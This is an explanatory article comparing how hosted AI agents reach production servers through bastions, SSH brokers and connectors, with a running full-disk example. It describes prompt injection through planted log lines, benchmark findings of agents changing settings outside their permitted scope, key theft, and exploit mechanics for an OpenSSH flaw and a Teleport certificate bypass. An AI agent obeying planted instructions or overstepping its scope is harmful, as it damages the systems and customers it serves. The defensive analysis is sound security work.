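# How remote AI agents reach production servers: bastion hosts, SSH brokers, outbound connectors and job queues compared

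## What a channel to a production server has to do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and issues actions. Many agents run on computers that belong to a model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or to a software vendor. The servers they operate often belong to another organization, such as a shop, bank or hospital. A production host is a server that runs a live service on which users or customers depend. A channel is the whole path by which an agent's request becomes a command on that host, including the network route, the credentials and the checks.

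Four designs for this channel are common. A bastion host is a single hardened server that all logins must pass through. An SSH broker issues short-lived login credentials and often relays the session. A connector is a small program inside the organisation's network that connects out to a remote service and passes requests inward. Vendors often call this program an agent too, which causes confusion. A job queue is a central list of tasks. A process on the organisation's side, called the worker, fetches its next task from this list.

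Suppose an online shop has 200 web servers, and the disk on one of them, web-117, fills up. The web service can no longer write to its log and starts returning errors to customers. The shop's hosted AI agent must find out what filled the disk, delete what it safely can, restart the web service and check that pages load again.

An engineer would do that with a handful of commands typed over SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a remote server through an encrypted connection. SSH normally listens on port 22, where a port is a numbered entrance at which a program waits for connections. A firewall allows or refuses connections by address, port and direction. A credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token, proves that a caller may come in. Root access is the administrator's unrestricted authority on a Linux server. Deleting system logs and restarting a service usually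 take root access or some part of it, so unless somebody narrows that access, anyone who can use it to free disk space on web-117 can also wipe the disk.

### Why organisations let AI agents operate live servers

AI coding tools create much of the demand for AI in keeping live services running, work that Google calls site reliability engineering (SRE). *AI in SRE*, a post by Malesevic and Heiser, attributes Google's turn to AI partly to complexity, since services now span more locations and more kinds of hardware, and change constantly. It adds that developers with AI coding tools ship orders of magnitude more code, which brings more chances to break something. The longer white paper behind the post, also titled *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, adds that human code review cannot keep pace with machine-written code, and that growing complexity outruns the usual ways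 of responding to incidents.

The white paper grades autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where software manages a whole incident and changes its plan as it goes. At L2, the software investigates and carries out changes, but a person must approve each plan. At L3, it acts alone in well-defined situations. AI Operator, the AI agent that responds first to Google's production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Google has run it across thousands of incidents. The agent has no direct access to low-level tools, so it submits a proposed change to Actus, a separate system that performs a dry run, confirms that the change targets an open incident, and hands the decision to a person if the risk looks high.

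The gains that Papapanagiotou and colleagues report come from more modest uses, in which AI informs a person who then decides. AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%, and AI-built investigation dashboards cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. The white paper gives no comparable figure for AI Operator.

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage similar to the shop's. Gemini CLI, an AI agent that engineers use from a terminal, proposed restarting the failing task. It chose the restart from a set of strictly typed tools instead of writing its own script. The engineer approved the restart, but it failed. The agent then noticed that only this job in the cluster was failing, traced the fault to a recent configuration change in under two minutes,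 and drafted the correction. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect the human approval step to loosen as confidence in such systems grows.

Other companies are doing this too. AWS sells an AI agent for operations, and *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that smaller platform teams are using AI agents to find root causes and speed up patching. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an AI agent at Kiro, Amazon's coding product, that diagnosed a 2:33 AM alarm in 13 minutes and 35 seconds and left the decision to the engineer on call. There, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The shop's job needs one of the rarer calls that change data, because a full disk stays full until something deletes a file.

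Security agencies are warier. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to require human approval where errors would have serious consequences. The examples that Cybersecurity Dive quotes include system resets. Restarting one of 200 web servers is a mild case compared with restarting all of them at once.

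### Who opens the connection, and who sends the requests

Every channel involves three parties: the model side, the control plane and the host. The model side is where the language model runs and the AI agent chooses its next action. The control plane is the central service that decides which requests may go to which hosts and issues or holds the authority to run them. The host executes the command. Google separates the model side (AI Operator) from the control plane (Actus). In a hosted product, one company may run both, so a single break-in could compromise both.

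With plain SSH, the caller opens the connection and sends the commands, so a firewall that blocks a stranger's connection also blocks the stranger's commands. With an outbound connector, the private network opens the connection, but the requests come from outside. Anthropic offers tunnels of this kind that let its Claude models reach private servers speaking the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which models call outside tools. A connector in the customer's network dials out to an edge server on port 7844, and the customer opens no inbound port. Requests then travel over that connection from Anthropic into the customer's network. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes "the connection, not the requests carried over it". OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar arrangement, in which a client inside the network repeatedly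 asks OpenAI for queued requests from OpenAI's products, passes each one to the private server and posts the answer back.

The difference matters because a firewall usually filters connections by where they start, refusing those from outside and allowing those from inside. Once a connection is open, data flows both ways, and if the traffic is encrypted, the firewall cannot tell a harmless request from a destructive one. Dialling out removes the listening port that anyone on the internet could probe for flaws or try with stolen passwords, but it does not limit who at the far end may send requests or what those requests may do.

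Those limits have to come from somewhere else, and the vendor leaves part of the job to the customer. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Anthropic controls access to the tunnel, while the customer guards the tunnel's tokens and keys, restricts the network around the connector and sets up authorisation on each server behind it. The tunnel does not log in to those servers. The shop's firewall could therefore admit no management connections to web-117, and a request from outside could still delete the server's files with root access.

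### Four failures

Any channel has to withstand four kinds of failure: the AI agent makes a mistake, someone misleads the agent through prompt injection, an outsider takes over the control plane, or an outsider takes over a host.

Errors are common even when nobody is attacking. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) broke realistic applications in 20 ways and gave AI agents an hour to repair each one. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a second trigger, and the AI agent stayed within its permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. All ten configurations together failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials. In 448 of those failures, the AI agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, most often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault.

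Many of the failures came after the AI agent had applied the complete fix. Trials that reached that point passed 69.6% of the time if the agent made no further changes, and 53.0% if it did. Harder tasks may explain some of that gap. Still, Fu and colleagues found AI agents undoing their own repairs, for instance by setting a limit on database connections correctly and then raising it past its ceiling. This is a reason for a channel to end the agent's access when the job is done, for example once web-117 has free space and a running service.

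*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents watch over a live test system while about sixty faults, many of them overlapping, arrived in an hour. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. That figure is harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the runs used two inexpensive models. None of the agents attempted an operation that the rules forbade outright, but in the worst case 35% of an agent's changes fell outside the part of the system that the incident affected. A list of forbidden commands would have caught none of those changes. In production, such errors can also spread faster than a human operator's.

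Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a log line or a support ticket, to redirect what the agent does. The attacker may need no access to the server. If a customer of the shop types something into the search box that crashes the software, the error message will often contain the customer's words, and the software writes that message to the log. An AI agent would read that same log to find out why web-117's disk is full.

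*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this route by planting 32 malicious instructions in realistic cloud logs and error reports and asking eight models to investigate. Many of the instructions were written as routine repair advice with an invented procedure number. The test system intercepted the commands before they could run. When told that they could investigate and fix problems, the models issued the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Adding an instruction not to carry out fixes brought most models to zero or near zero, though Llama remained at 30%. The shop can't use that remedy, because its AI agent is there to carry out a fix. Filters didn't help much either. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 instructions and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it.

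Newer models have since replaced the ones Shah tested, and his test tools accepted any command, so his percentages are no guide to a careful deployment today. The underlying weakness is harder to fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and The Record quotes its view that no product can fully remove the risk. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can look for. They want fixed checks outside the model, which in a channel can sit in the control plane or on the host.

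In a control-plane compromise, an outsider takes over the control plane through a flaw or a stolen credential and can then command the hosts without misleading anybody. When an AI agent errs or follows a planted instruction, a sound control plane can still reject the request. A compromised one sends commands with valid authority, and the hosts run them unless they have some check of their own. The control plane may well have authority over all 200 of the shop's servers, even though the AI agent needed only one that evening.

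The remaining failure starts on the server, when an outsider breaks into web-117, for example through a bug in the shop's software. That server is lost for the moment, and the concern is that the attack could spread to the other 199. A credential left on web-117 may give the outsider access to neighbouring servers. The outsider also controls everything the AI agent reads there, including logs and command output, and can use it for prompt injection against an agent that has access to the rest of the fleet.

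### Three questions for every design

A channel's attack surface, meaning what an attacker can reach, includes its listening ports, the flaws in its software, the credentials that open it and every input the system acts on. With an AI agent, those inputs include the log on web-117.

How much an outsider gains by taking over the control plane depends on how many hosts it commands, how long its credentials last, and whether a host will run any text it receives or only declared actions. Declared actions are operations defined in advance with a fixed program and checked arguments.

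A channel should let a person stop the AI agent in time. Google gave Actus what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button", which lets engineers pause all actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the permission to act without approval across the whole fleet. Few channels have all of these controls, and closing the connection is a poor substitute because a command already running on a host may continue. The engineer on call at the shop might have to end an open session, kill a command that is deleting the wrong directory, and remove a restart that is still waiting in a queue.

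## The bastion host: one guarded server that everyone logs in through

The shop may well already have a bastion host, also called a jump host or jump box, for its engineers. The bastion listens for SSH connections on port 22, and the 200 web servers accept SSH only from the bastion's address, so a stranger on the internet can't try to log in to web-117.

### The disk on web-117, step by step

An administrator first creates a pair of keys for the AI agent. The agent's vendor stores the private key on the machine where the agent's commands start. The administrator adds the public key to the authorized_keys file on both the bastion and web-117. Anyone with the private key can then log in to both servers.

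When the alert arrives, the AI agent decides to look at the disk. A tool on the vendor's side runs the ordinary SSH client and names the bastion as the jump host:

```
ssh -J ai@bastion.shop.example ai@web-117 "df -h"
```

1. The client connects to the bastion, which sends its host key. The client compares this key with a stored copy to make sure that it has reached the right machine. The two sides agree on a secret session key, and the client proves that it holds the agent's private key.
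2. The client asks the bastion to open a network connection to port 22 on web-117 and to pass bytes in both directions.
3. Through that connection, the client starts a second SSH session, with web-117 itself. This session has its own host key, session key and login.
4. The SSH server on web-117 hands the command to the account's shell, which runs it. The output returns by the same route.

The agent sends further commands the same way. It finds an enormous debug log, deletes it, restarts the web service and requests a page to see whether it loads. To delete the log and restart the service, the agent's account needs root access, usually through sudo, a program that runs a command as the administrator. Nothing on the bastion checks whether the log should be deleted.

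### Whether the bastion can read the commands

The `-J` option turns on OpenSSH's ProxyJump feature. According to the OpenSSH client manual, *ssh_config(5)*, the client makes an SSH connection to the jump host and then sets up a forwarded connection from there to the target. The bastion has no key to the inner session, so it relays the commands as encrypted bytes. Its log can record that the AI agent connected to web-117 at 2:40 AM, but not whether the agent listed files or deleted them. A company that wants a record of the commands must either keep one on web-117, where an agent with root access could erase it, or trust the vendor's record.

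An intruder on the bastion can't read the commands either, if the client already knows web-117's host key. But some automated clients accept any host key on first contact, which would let an intruder answer in web-117's place. The intruder couldn't reuse the login signature on the real web-117, because it covers only that one session. They could still send the agent fake logs, which is another way to attempt prompt injection. The shop can prevent this by giving the client the host keys of all 200 servers in advance.

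In the other form of the design, the agent's SSH session ends at the bastion. The bastion decrypts each command and sends it on to web-117 in a separate session, so it can record commands, block some of them, or hold them until an engineer approves. An intruder on this bastion can do the same, and can also change commands on their way through. The intruder can also use whatever credential the bastion presents to the web servers, and that credential may work on all 200.

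Filtering shell commands is difficult because a shell is a programming language, and the same text can do different things depending on where it runs. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, describes a filter for AI agents that launch jobs on supercomputers. It checks the script a command names before letting the command run. During development, when a command changed directory and then launched `job.sh`, the filter read one file but the supercomputer would have run another. The filter now refuses a script named by a relative path after a change of directory, along with any launch it cannot fully parse. That is workable for job launches, which follow a few fixed patterns, but an agent investigating a full disk uses a much wider range of commands, and a filter this strict would often block ones it needs.

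### The listening port: CVE-2024-6387

A bastion's SSH server has to process data from clients that have not yet logged in, so anyone who can connect can try to exploit a flaw in that part of the program. The security company Qualys (2024) found such a flaw, CVE-2024-6387, in OpenSSH, the usual SSH software on Linux, and counted over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet.

By default, OpenSSH gives a caller 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the program and writes a log entry. On Linux systems that use glibc, the most common C library, writing that entry can involve allocating memory. If the alarm interrupts the program halfway through another memory allocation, the allocator's records are inconsistent. An attacker who has sent carefully prepared data can exploit this to run their own code. The affected part of OpenSSH runs as root, so a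 successful attacker controls the machine without a password or key.

The attack depends on timing. Qualys's technical advisory, *regreSSHion* (2024), reports that it took about 10,000 tries on average against the then-current version of Debian Linux. The server accepted 100 connections every 120 seconds, so 10,000 tries took three to four hours. Linux also loads library code at a random address, which Qualys could guess only half the time, so the average rose to six to eight hours.

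These results come from 32-bit virtual machines on a mostly stable network. Most production servers are 64-bit, where guessing the address is much harder. Qualys had begun work on a 64-bit attack but paused it to warn OpenSSH's developers. The notes to OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), which fixed the flaw, call such an attack possible but not yet demonstrated. The public GCVE (2024) record, last updated in May 2026, includes CISA's assessment that a proof of concept exists, that attackers cannot readily automate the attack, and that a successful one gives total control. The flaw is therefore more useful against a single valuable target, such as a bastion, than against millions of servers.

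OpenSSH's developers fixed the same flaw in 2006, but a code change in October 2020 accidentally removed the safeguard, leaving versions from 8.5p1 up to 9.8p1 vulnerable. Qualys still considers OpenSSH among the most secure software in the world, but bastion owners had to patch quickly. For those who couldn't, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2024), in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 9.8 released*, suggested turning off the login timer. This prevents the alarm from going off, but it also lets strangers hold unfinished logins open indefinitely, and enough of these logins could keep the AI agent and the engineers out.

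Version 9.8 also made the listening program smaller and began to block addresses that repeatedly fail to log in or that crash the server. OpenSSH advises operators to review the blocking if many users share an address. AI agents are likely to share addresses, since a vendor may send many customers' traffic through a few of them. If another of the vendor's customers attacked the shop's bastion, the bastion might block the shop's own agent during an outage.

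The shop can reduce the risk from flaws like this by setting its firewall to allow connections to the bastion only from the vendor's and the engineers' addresses. An attacker who takes over the bastion anyway doesn't automatically gain access to web-117, because with ProxyJump the bastion need not hold any key to the web servers. But the web servers accept connections from the bastion, so if they run the same flawed version, the attacker can repeat the attack on each of them. They therefore need the patch too, though the bastion needs it first.

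### Stolen keys, borrowed keys and onward connections

An attacker who steals the AI agent's private key can log in without exploiting a software flaw. According to *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, 2015 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, programs usually keep their SSH keys in unencrypted files because nobody is present to type a passphrase. NIST adds that some large enterprises have hundreds of thousands or millions of keys for automated access, and that many organisations don't know how many they have or who holds copies.

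With a hosted AI agent, the key file is also on another company's computers. The University of Tartu course page *Secure SSH access* describes a similar arrangement, in which students store a server's private key in GitLab, a service for building and deploying software. This is quick to set up and needs no extra infrastructure. But a stolen key keeps working until somebody removes it, possibly months or years later, and it is hard to tell from the server's log which job used it. The key also has to be removed from every server that accepts it. A bastion makes removal easier. If the shop removes the key there, the agent can't start new logins to any of the 200 servers, though sessions already open may continue.

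An AI agent can also leak its key. If the agent can read its key file, an attacker could plant an instruction in a log to make it print the contents. The vendor can avoid this by keeping the key in a separate process that opens connections for the agent without giving it access to the key.

If the SSH session ends at the bastion, the onward login to web-117 needs its own credential. The shop can store one on the bastion, or the bastion can use the AI agent's key through OpenSSH's agent forwarding, which is named after ssh-agent, a program that holds private keys and is unrelated to AI. When web-117 requests proof of identity, the bastion forwards the request to ssh-agent on the vendor's side, which signs it. The private key never leaves the vendor, but anyone with root access on the bastion can also request signatures and use them to log in wherever the key works.

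Attackers often exploit this, according to Miller's *SSH agent restriction* (2022), which recommends ProxyJump instead. Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host* gives the same advice. Since version 8.9, OpenSSH can limit a forwarded key to named destinations, such as web-117 by way of the bastion. An intruder on the bastion can then still use the key on web-117, but not on the other 199 servers. ssh-agent can also ask a person to confirm each use of a key, but Miller considers that prompt fairly easy to abuse, and when an AI agent works at night, nobody is there to answer it.

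ProxyJump has its own weakness because it relies on port forwarding, which relays connections through the bastion. Unless the shop restricts the destinations, a user who can reach port 22 on web-117 could also reach the customer database. *Access a bastion host by using Session Manager*, an AWS guide by Chotkowski and Kowalik, shows how a single option turns an SSH connection into a general-purpose proxy. Disabling port forwarding does not help if the account still has a shell on the bastion, as Red Hat's *CVE-2004-1653* points out. The user can run another program from that shell to relay the connections.

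### What restrictions on a key can narrow

OpenSSH lets an administrator attach restrictions to each key in authorized_keys. The shop could write one line on the bastion and another on web-117:

```
# on the bastion
restrict,port-forwarding,permitopen="web-117:22",command="/bin/false",from="203.0.113.7" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...

# on web-117
restrict,command="/usr/local/sbin/clear-old-logs",from="10.0.0.5" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...
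```

OpenBSD's *sshd* manual defines these options. `restrict` turns off every kind of forwarding and the interactive terminal. On the bastion, `port-forwarding` turns relaying back on, and `permitopen` limits outgoing connections to port 22 on web-117. `command` sets the only program the key can run, whatever the client requests. On the bastion this is `/bin/false`, which does nothing, so the agent gets no shell there. ProxyJump still works because a forced command does not apply to forwarded connections. For the same reason, a forced command without `restrict` would leave forwarding open.

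The `from` option limits the addresses from which the key works. Without it, according to OpenBSD's manual, an intruder with a stolen key can log in from anywhere in the world. The line on web-117 gives the bastion's internal address because connections reach web-117 from there. The example omits `expiry-time`, which sets a date after which the server refuses the key.

Together these restrictions can limit a stolen key to running one clean-up program on one server, instead of opening a root shell. They also help against prompt injection, because a misled AI agent can run only that program. The address check doesn't stop a misled agent, which connects from the correct address. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has broken into the vendor's network, and if the vendor's customers share addresses, it may let another customer's traffic through. An attack like the one on CVE-2024-6387 needs no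 valid key, so stopping it takes a firewall rule or a patch rather than key restrictions.

A forced command doesn't suit an investigation, because nobody can say in advance which directories the AI agent will need to list, which files it will need to measure or which logs it will need to read to find what filled the disk. The shop could give the agent several keys, one for each operation. It could also make the forced command a script that reads the agent's original request, which OpenSSH passes along, and picks from a short list of allowed commands. If the script passes the request to a shell, the agent can run commands that aren't on the list. If the agent gets root access on web-117 by some other means, it can edit authorized_keys and remove the restrictions.

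### Computing centres where SSH is the only way in

Metere writes that supercomputers at most national laboratories and classified facilities can be reached only over SSH, usually behind a bastion and two-factor login and often with port forwarding turned off. Administrators are also reluctant to install new system software, which leaves few other ways to connect. At least one university centre forbids AI agents from submitting jobs unless a person approves each action.

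Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a system that lets AI agents work within these rules, so the site doesn't have to change them. The agent can run on the operator's computer. The operator logs in once at a terminal with the passwords and codes the site requires. OpenSSH keeps that connection open, and the agent's SSH commands use it without a new login. If the connection drops, the agent has to wait until the operator logs in again.

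This satisfies the site's login rules, but two-factor login now confirms only that a person was present at the start of the session. The site can't distinguish the person's later commands from the agent's. Enclawed therefore checks commands before they leave the operator's computer. Its filter allows connections only to listed servers and bastions, refuses every kind of forwarding, and applies the same rules to remote and local commands. It accepts remote job scripts only from a designated directory, because it keeps a local copy of that directory and can read the scripts there.

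The filter runs on the same machine as the AI agent, and Metere assumes that an intruder on that machine can disable it. As a safeguard, separate programs on the supercomputer pause a running job if a group of coordinating servers stops renewing the job's permission.

In one test, 16 AI agents running a small Gemma 4 model followed planted instructions and attempted 24 job launches. The filter denied all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. In the more limited SSH test, a supervised job ran to completion, but one computer served as both the operator's machine and the cluster, and a stand-in program replaced the SSH client because no SSH server was available. The test therefore involved neither a bastion nor two-factor login.

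This arrangement would be awkward for the shop because its AI agent runs on the vendor's computers. An engineer would have to log in from there and leave the connection open overnight in case a disk filled up.

### The case for a bastion, and the case against

The main advantage of a bastion is that the customer owns it. Engineers already know SSH, and the customer's own machines hold the files that set who may log in. NIST recommends SSH keys for automated access partly because an auditor can read those files and see who has access. A plain bastion also doesn't depend on an outside control plane. An attacker who takes over the AI vendor can do whatever the agent's keys allow, which may be very little if the customer has restricted them well. The University of Tartu warns that brokers and proxies add a central service on which all access depends. A bastion can fail too, but the customer can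 rebuild it without waiting for another company.

Michael Shieh argues against bastions in a guest post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Shieh writes that most companies don't limit where users can go after logging in to the bastion, that users can copy files freely, that most setups can't replay a session, and that a bastion doubles the work of managing keys. Shieh's company, Appaegis, sells a replacement for bastions, and the post includes no evidence for what most companies do. Shieh also concedes that a bastion is better than exposing every server to the internet.

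Much of this criticism applies to carelessly configured bastions. The shop can limit onward connections with `permitopen` and firewall rules, and it can record sessions if SSH ends at the bastion. The objection about keys is harder to answer. Shieh recommends replacing keys every three months. If the AI agent had a separate key for each of the 200 web servers, it would need 800 replacements a year, and more if each operation had its own key. A single key for the whole fleet would be far easier to manage, but a thief could use it on every server.

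Chotkowski and Kowalik keep the bastion but remove its open port and long-lived keys. A user uploads a new public key, which the bastion accepts for only 60 seconds, and connects through AWS's Session Manager. Chotkowski and Kowalik present the design as a proof of concept that needs adjusting before production use, and AWS has its own services to promote. The design would leave the shop with much less to guard, but access to the bastion would depend on AWS permissions. SSH brokers also replace the permanent key, but with a certificate that expires within minutes or hours.

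## The SSH broker: short-lived credentials and relayed sessions

An SSH broker removes the need for the permanent key that causes trouble on a bastion. For each job, the AI agent's side makes a new key pair and asks the broker for a certificate, which lets the holder of that key log in under specified conditions until a set time. The broker signs the certificate with the private key of a certificate authority (CA). The web servers store only the CA's public key, so the shop no longer has to add, replace and remove the agent's keys on 200 machines.

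Some brokers only sign credentials and leave the caller to connect to the host. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores and issues secrets, can work this way. Teleport, from the company of the same name, also relays the session to the host and records it.

### What an SSH certificate contains

OpenSSH has supported certificates since 2010, and Miller (2026), in *SSH Certificate Format*, sets out the format as a draft internet standard. The following certificate, laid out roughly as OpenSSH displays one, would let the AI agent log in to web-117 during a period of ten minutes:

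```
Type:             ssh-ed25519 user certificate
Public key:       SHA256:Qm3v... (the agent's new key)
Key ID:           "shop-ai incident-5512"
Serial:           48213
Valid:            from 2026-12-05T02:40:00 to 2026-12-05T02:50:00
Principals:       repair-web-117
Critical options: force-command /usr/local/sbin/clear-old-logs
                  source-address 10.0.0.5/32
Extensions:       (none)
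Signing CA:       SHA256:8xTz... (the shop's CA)
Signature:        ...
```

- The public key ties the certificate to one private key. A thief who copies the certificate without that private key can't log in.
- The key ID is a readable name for the server's logs. The serial number lets an administrator block this one certificate.
- The validity period sets when the server will accept a login. Its end doesn't necessarily close a session that is already open.
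- The principals are the names under which the holder may log in, usually Linux account names. User certificates have no standard field for the host, so a certificate for the principal `ai` would work on every server that trusts the CA and has an account of that name. Miller's draft lets each server decide what a principal means. The shop can therefore invent the name `repair-web-117` and configure only web-117 to accept it.
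- Critical options are restrictions. `force-command` fixes the program that runs, as it does in authorized_keys, and `source-address` limits where the connection may come from, in this case the bastion's internal address. A server that doesn't recognise a critical option must refuse the certificate.
- Extensions grant extras such as port forwarding or an interactive terminal. A server ignores any it doesn't recognise, and this certificate grants none.
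- The signature covers everything above it, so changing ten minutes to ten years makes the certificate invalid.

The restrictions are much the same as those an administrator can write beside a key on the server, but here they are part of the certificate. The broker could issue one certificate for an unprivileged account, so that the AI agent can look for the cause, and a second that allows it to run only the clean-up program. Nobody would have to edit a file on web-117 between the two. The first certificate would still give the agent a shell in which it can run any command that account is permitted to run.

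Miller's format has no built-in way to revoke a certificate before it expires. Miller recommends that servers have a way to refuse individual certificates, such as a simple list of blocked serial numbers. The shop would have to get that list to all 200 servers before the thief logged in, so a short lifetime is more dependable protection.

### Signing only: Vault

In the procedure HashiCorp describes, an engineer creates a key pair, logs in to Vault through the company's identity provider (the central service that handles staff logins), and sends Vault the public key. Vault signs the key and returns a certificate. The engineer then connects to the host, which checks that the signature comes from a certificate authority it trusts. For the shop's AI agent, a program on the vendor's side would take the same steps with a machine login.

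Vault plays no further part in the connection after it returns the certificate. The host needs no software beyond its ordinary SSH server, and if Vault goes down, certificates it has already issued continue to work until they expire. But Vault doesn't provide a route to web-117, so the shop must either expose port 22 on its web servers or keep its bastion. Vault also can't record or end the session, because the session never passes through it.

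A Vault role, a set of rules for what Vault may sign, determines how narrow the certificates are. The sample role in HashiCorp's *Signed SSH certificates* gives certificates a lifetime of 30 minutes, but it accepts any login name and lets the caller request port forwarding. According to HashiCorp's *SSH secrets engine (API)*, a role also lets callers request any critical options unless an administrator lists the permitted ones. If the shop relies on a forced command, it must ensure that the agent's side can't omit or replace that command.

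### Signing and relaying: Teleport

According to Teleport, its control plane has two parts. The Auth Service holds the CA keys, roles and recordings. The Proxy Service faces the internet and accepts connections from callers. The shop can run both itself or pay Teleport to run them.

Each web server runs a connector, which Teleport calls an agent. According to Teleport, the connector usually dials out to the Proxy Service and holds open an SSH connection called a reverse tunnel. When a caller asks for web-117, the proxy sends the session down that server's tunnel. The servers need no inbound firewall rules, as GitLab's *Teleport Administration* notes about GitLab's own machines. An older mode, in which the proxy dials the hosts directly, works only for customers who run their own control plane.

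An engineer proves their identity with a password and a second factor. For a machine, Teleport provides a program called `tbot`, which runs beside the software that needs access. In one of the two methods that Teleport's *Machine & Workload Identity Architecture* describes, `tbot` presents a single-use secret token to get its first certificate, then uses each certificate to obtain the next. A thief who copied a certificate could keep renewing it too, so Teleport numbers the renewals. If the thief renews first, the genuine `tbot` presents an outdated number and Teleport locks the account, which stops the thief but also the AI agent, perhaps during an outage.

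Alternatively, `tbot` can rely on a cloud provider such as AWS to confirm the identity of the machine it runs on. Teleport prefers this method because there is no secret to steal. But a hosted AI agent runs on the vendor's machine. If the vendor ran every customer's agent under the same cloud identity, Teleport couldn't tell the shop's agent from another customer's.

**Checking policy.** The Auth Service looks up the role an administrator gave the agent. The example role in Teleport's *Machine & Workload Identity with Server Access* allows root logins on every server, and the guide advises users to narrow it to the hosts they need. Narrowing it is difficult for the shop because nobody knows in advance which of the 200 disks will fill up. Either the agent has standing access to every server, or somebody grants it access to one server when the alert arrives.

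**Getting approval.** Teleport's *Just-in-Time Access Requests* describes the second option. A user asks for a role or a single server for a limited time, and one or more reviewers approve or deny the request. Users can't approve their own requests, but administrators can set up automatic reviews. The full feature requires the paid edition.

GitLab uses this process for its engineers. According to GitLab's *SSH Access to a Host via Teleport*, an engineer asks a manager for approval, logs in again with the approved request's number, and then connects. The access lasts 12 hours and, according to GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow*, covers multiple sessions. That suits a person who may need to come back to a problem. An AI agent could run thousands of commands in 12 hours on one approval, which the manager would have given without seeing any of them. A shorter period would help, as would limiting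 the request to web-117. The shop would also need a manager available to approve the request at 2:40 AM.

Teleport says it is still developing a design in which an AI agent acts for a person and remains subject to the usual approvals. In June 2026, its platform for running AI agents added a public beta of Delegated Identity, which ties an agent's access to an identity and a task.

**Issuing the certificate and relaying the session.** `tbot` writes the private key and certificate to a directory, and the agent's tool connects through the proxy:

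```
tsh -i /opt/machine-id/identity --proxy broker.shop.example:443 ssh ai@web-117 "df -h"
```

The directory also contains the public key of a second CA, which signs the hosts' certificates. The client can use this key to recognise all 200 servers without storing a key for each. Teleport's connector on web-117 checks the agent's certificate and role before it runs the command.

Any process that can read the directory can act as the AI agent until the certificate expires. `tbot` stores the credentials it uses to get new certificates elsewhere, and Teleport recommends a separate Linux user for them. If the shop's vendor follows that advice, a planted instruction might trick the agent into revealing a key that soon stops working, but not the credentials needed to get another.

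### What an attacker can reach

Callers and the connectors on the web servers must be able to reach Teleport's proxy, so it has a listening port, like a bastion. In its standard mode, SSH encrypts the session from the client to web-117, and Teleport says the proxy stores no secrets and can't read the traffic. An intruder on the proxy is then in roughly the same position as an intruder on a ProxyJump bastion.

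A proxy that records a session must decrypt it, as a bastion does when it terminates SSH. An intruder on the proxy could then read the session and the client keys in the proxy's memory. Teleport considers this mode less secure, but uses it automatically for servers that run ordinary OpenSSH without the Teleport connector. A company that does not install new software on its hosts therefore has more to protect at the proxy.

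The signing key is more valuable than anything on the proxy, because whoever has it can make a certificate that every host trusting the CA will accept. Miller recommends isolating the key in a separate signing service, storing it in dedicated hardware, or keeping it offline when nobody needs it. Keeping it offline doesn't suit a broker that must sign certificates for an AI agent at any hour.

An attacker who can't steal the signing key may still get the broker to use it. Someone who takes over an engineer's account at the identity provider can obtain valid certificates for whatever that engineer is allowed to reach, and an approver's account would let them approve access requests. Teleport suggests giving approvers little access themselves so that they are less attractive targets. Someone who can edit roles could give the AI agent root access everywhere and wait for it to read a log containing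 malicious instructions.

An AI agent can also still misuse the shell. Teleport's *AI Agents with Machine & Workload Identity*, like Christodorescu and colleagues, calls for fixed checks outside the model. The accompanying demonstration gives an agent read-only access to Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers. Kubernetes requests have a fixed structure that a broker can check. The SSH role in Teleport's guide restricts the agent to certain hosts and Linux accounts, but doesn't restrict its commands. If a planted log line leads the agent to delete the shop's product images, the broker will relay that command just as it would relay `df -h`, and ten minutes is enough time to run it.

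### The Teleport authentication bypass, CVE-2025-49825

In June 2025, Teleport disclosed a flaw that could let users bypass the limits in their certificates. A certificate's user holds a private key and can sign a second certificate with it. The server has to reject that second certificate because an ordinary user signed it, not the CA. Miller's draft states that implementations "MUST NOT accept certificate keys as CA keys".

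In *How Two Small Bugs Led to a Critical Vulnerability*, Picard (2026) explains how Teleport broke that rule. Its code accepted a user's certificate as a valid signer. This mistake would have been harmless on its own, but Teleport's SSH library, Go's x/crypto/ssh, also accepted certificates where it should have accepted only CA keys. Anyone holding the AI agent's ten-minute certificate for web-117 could have used it to sign another certificate for the root account, valid for years.

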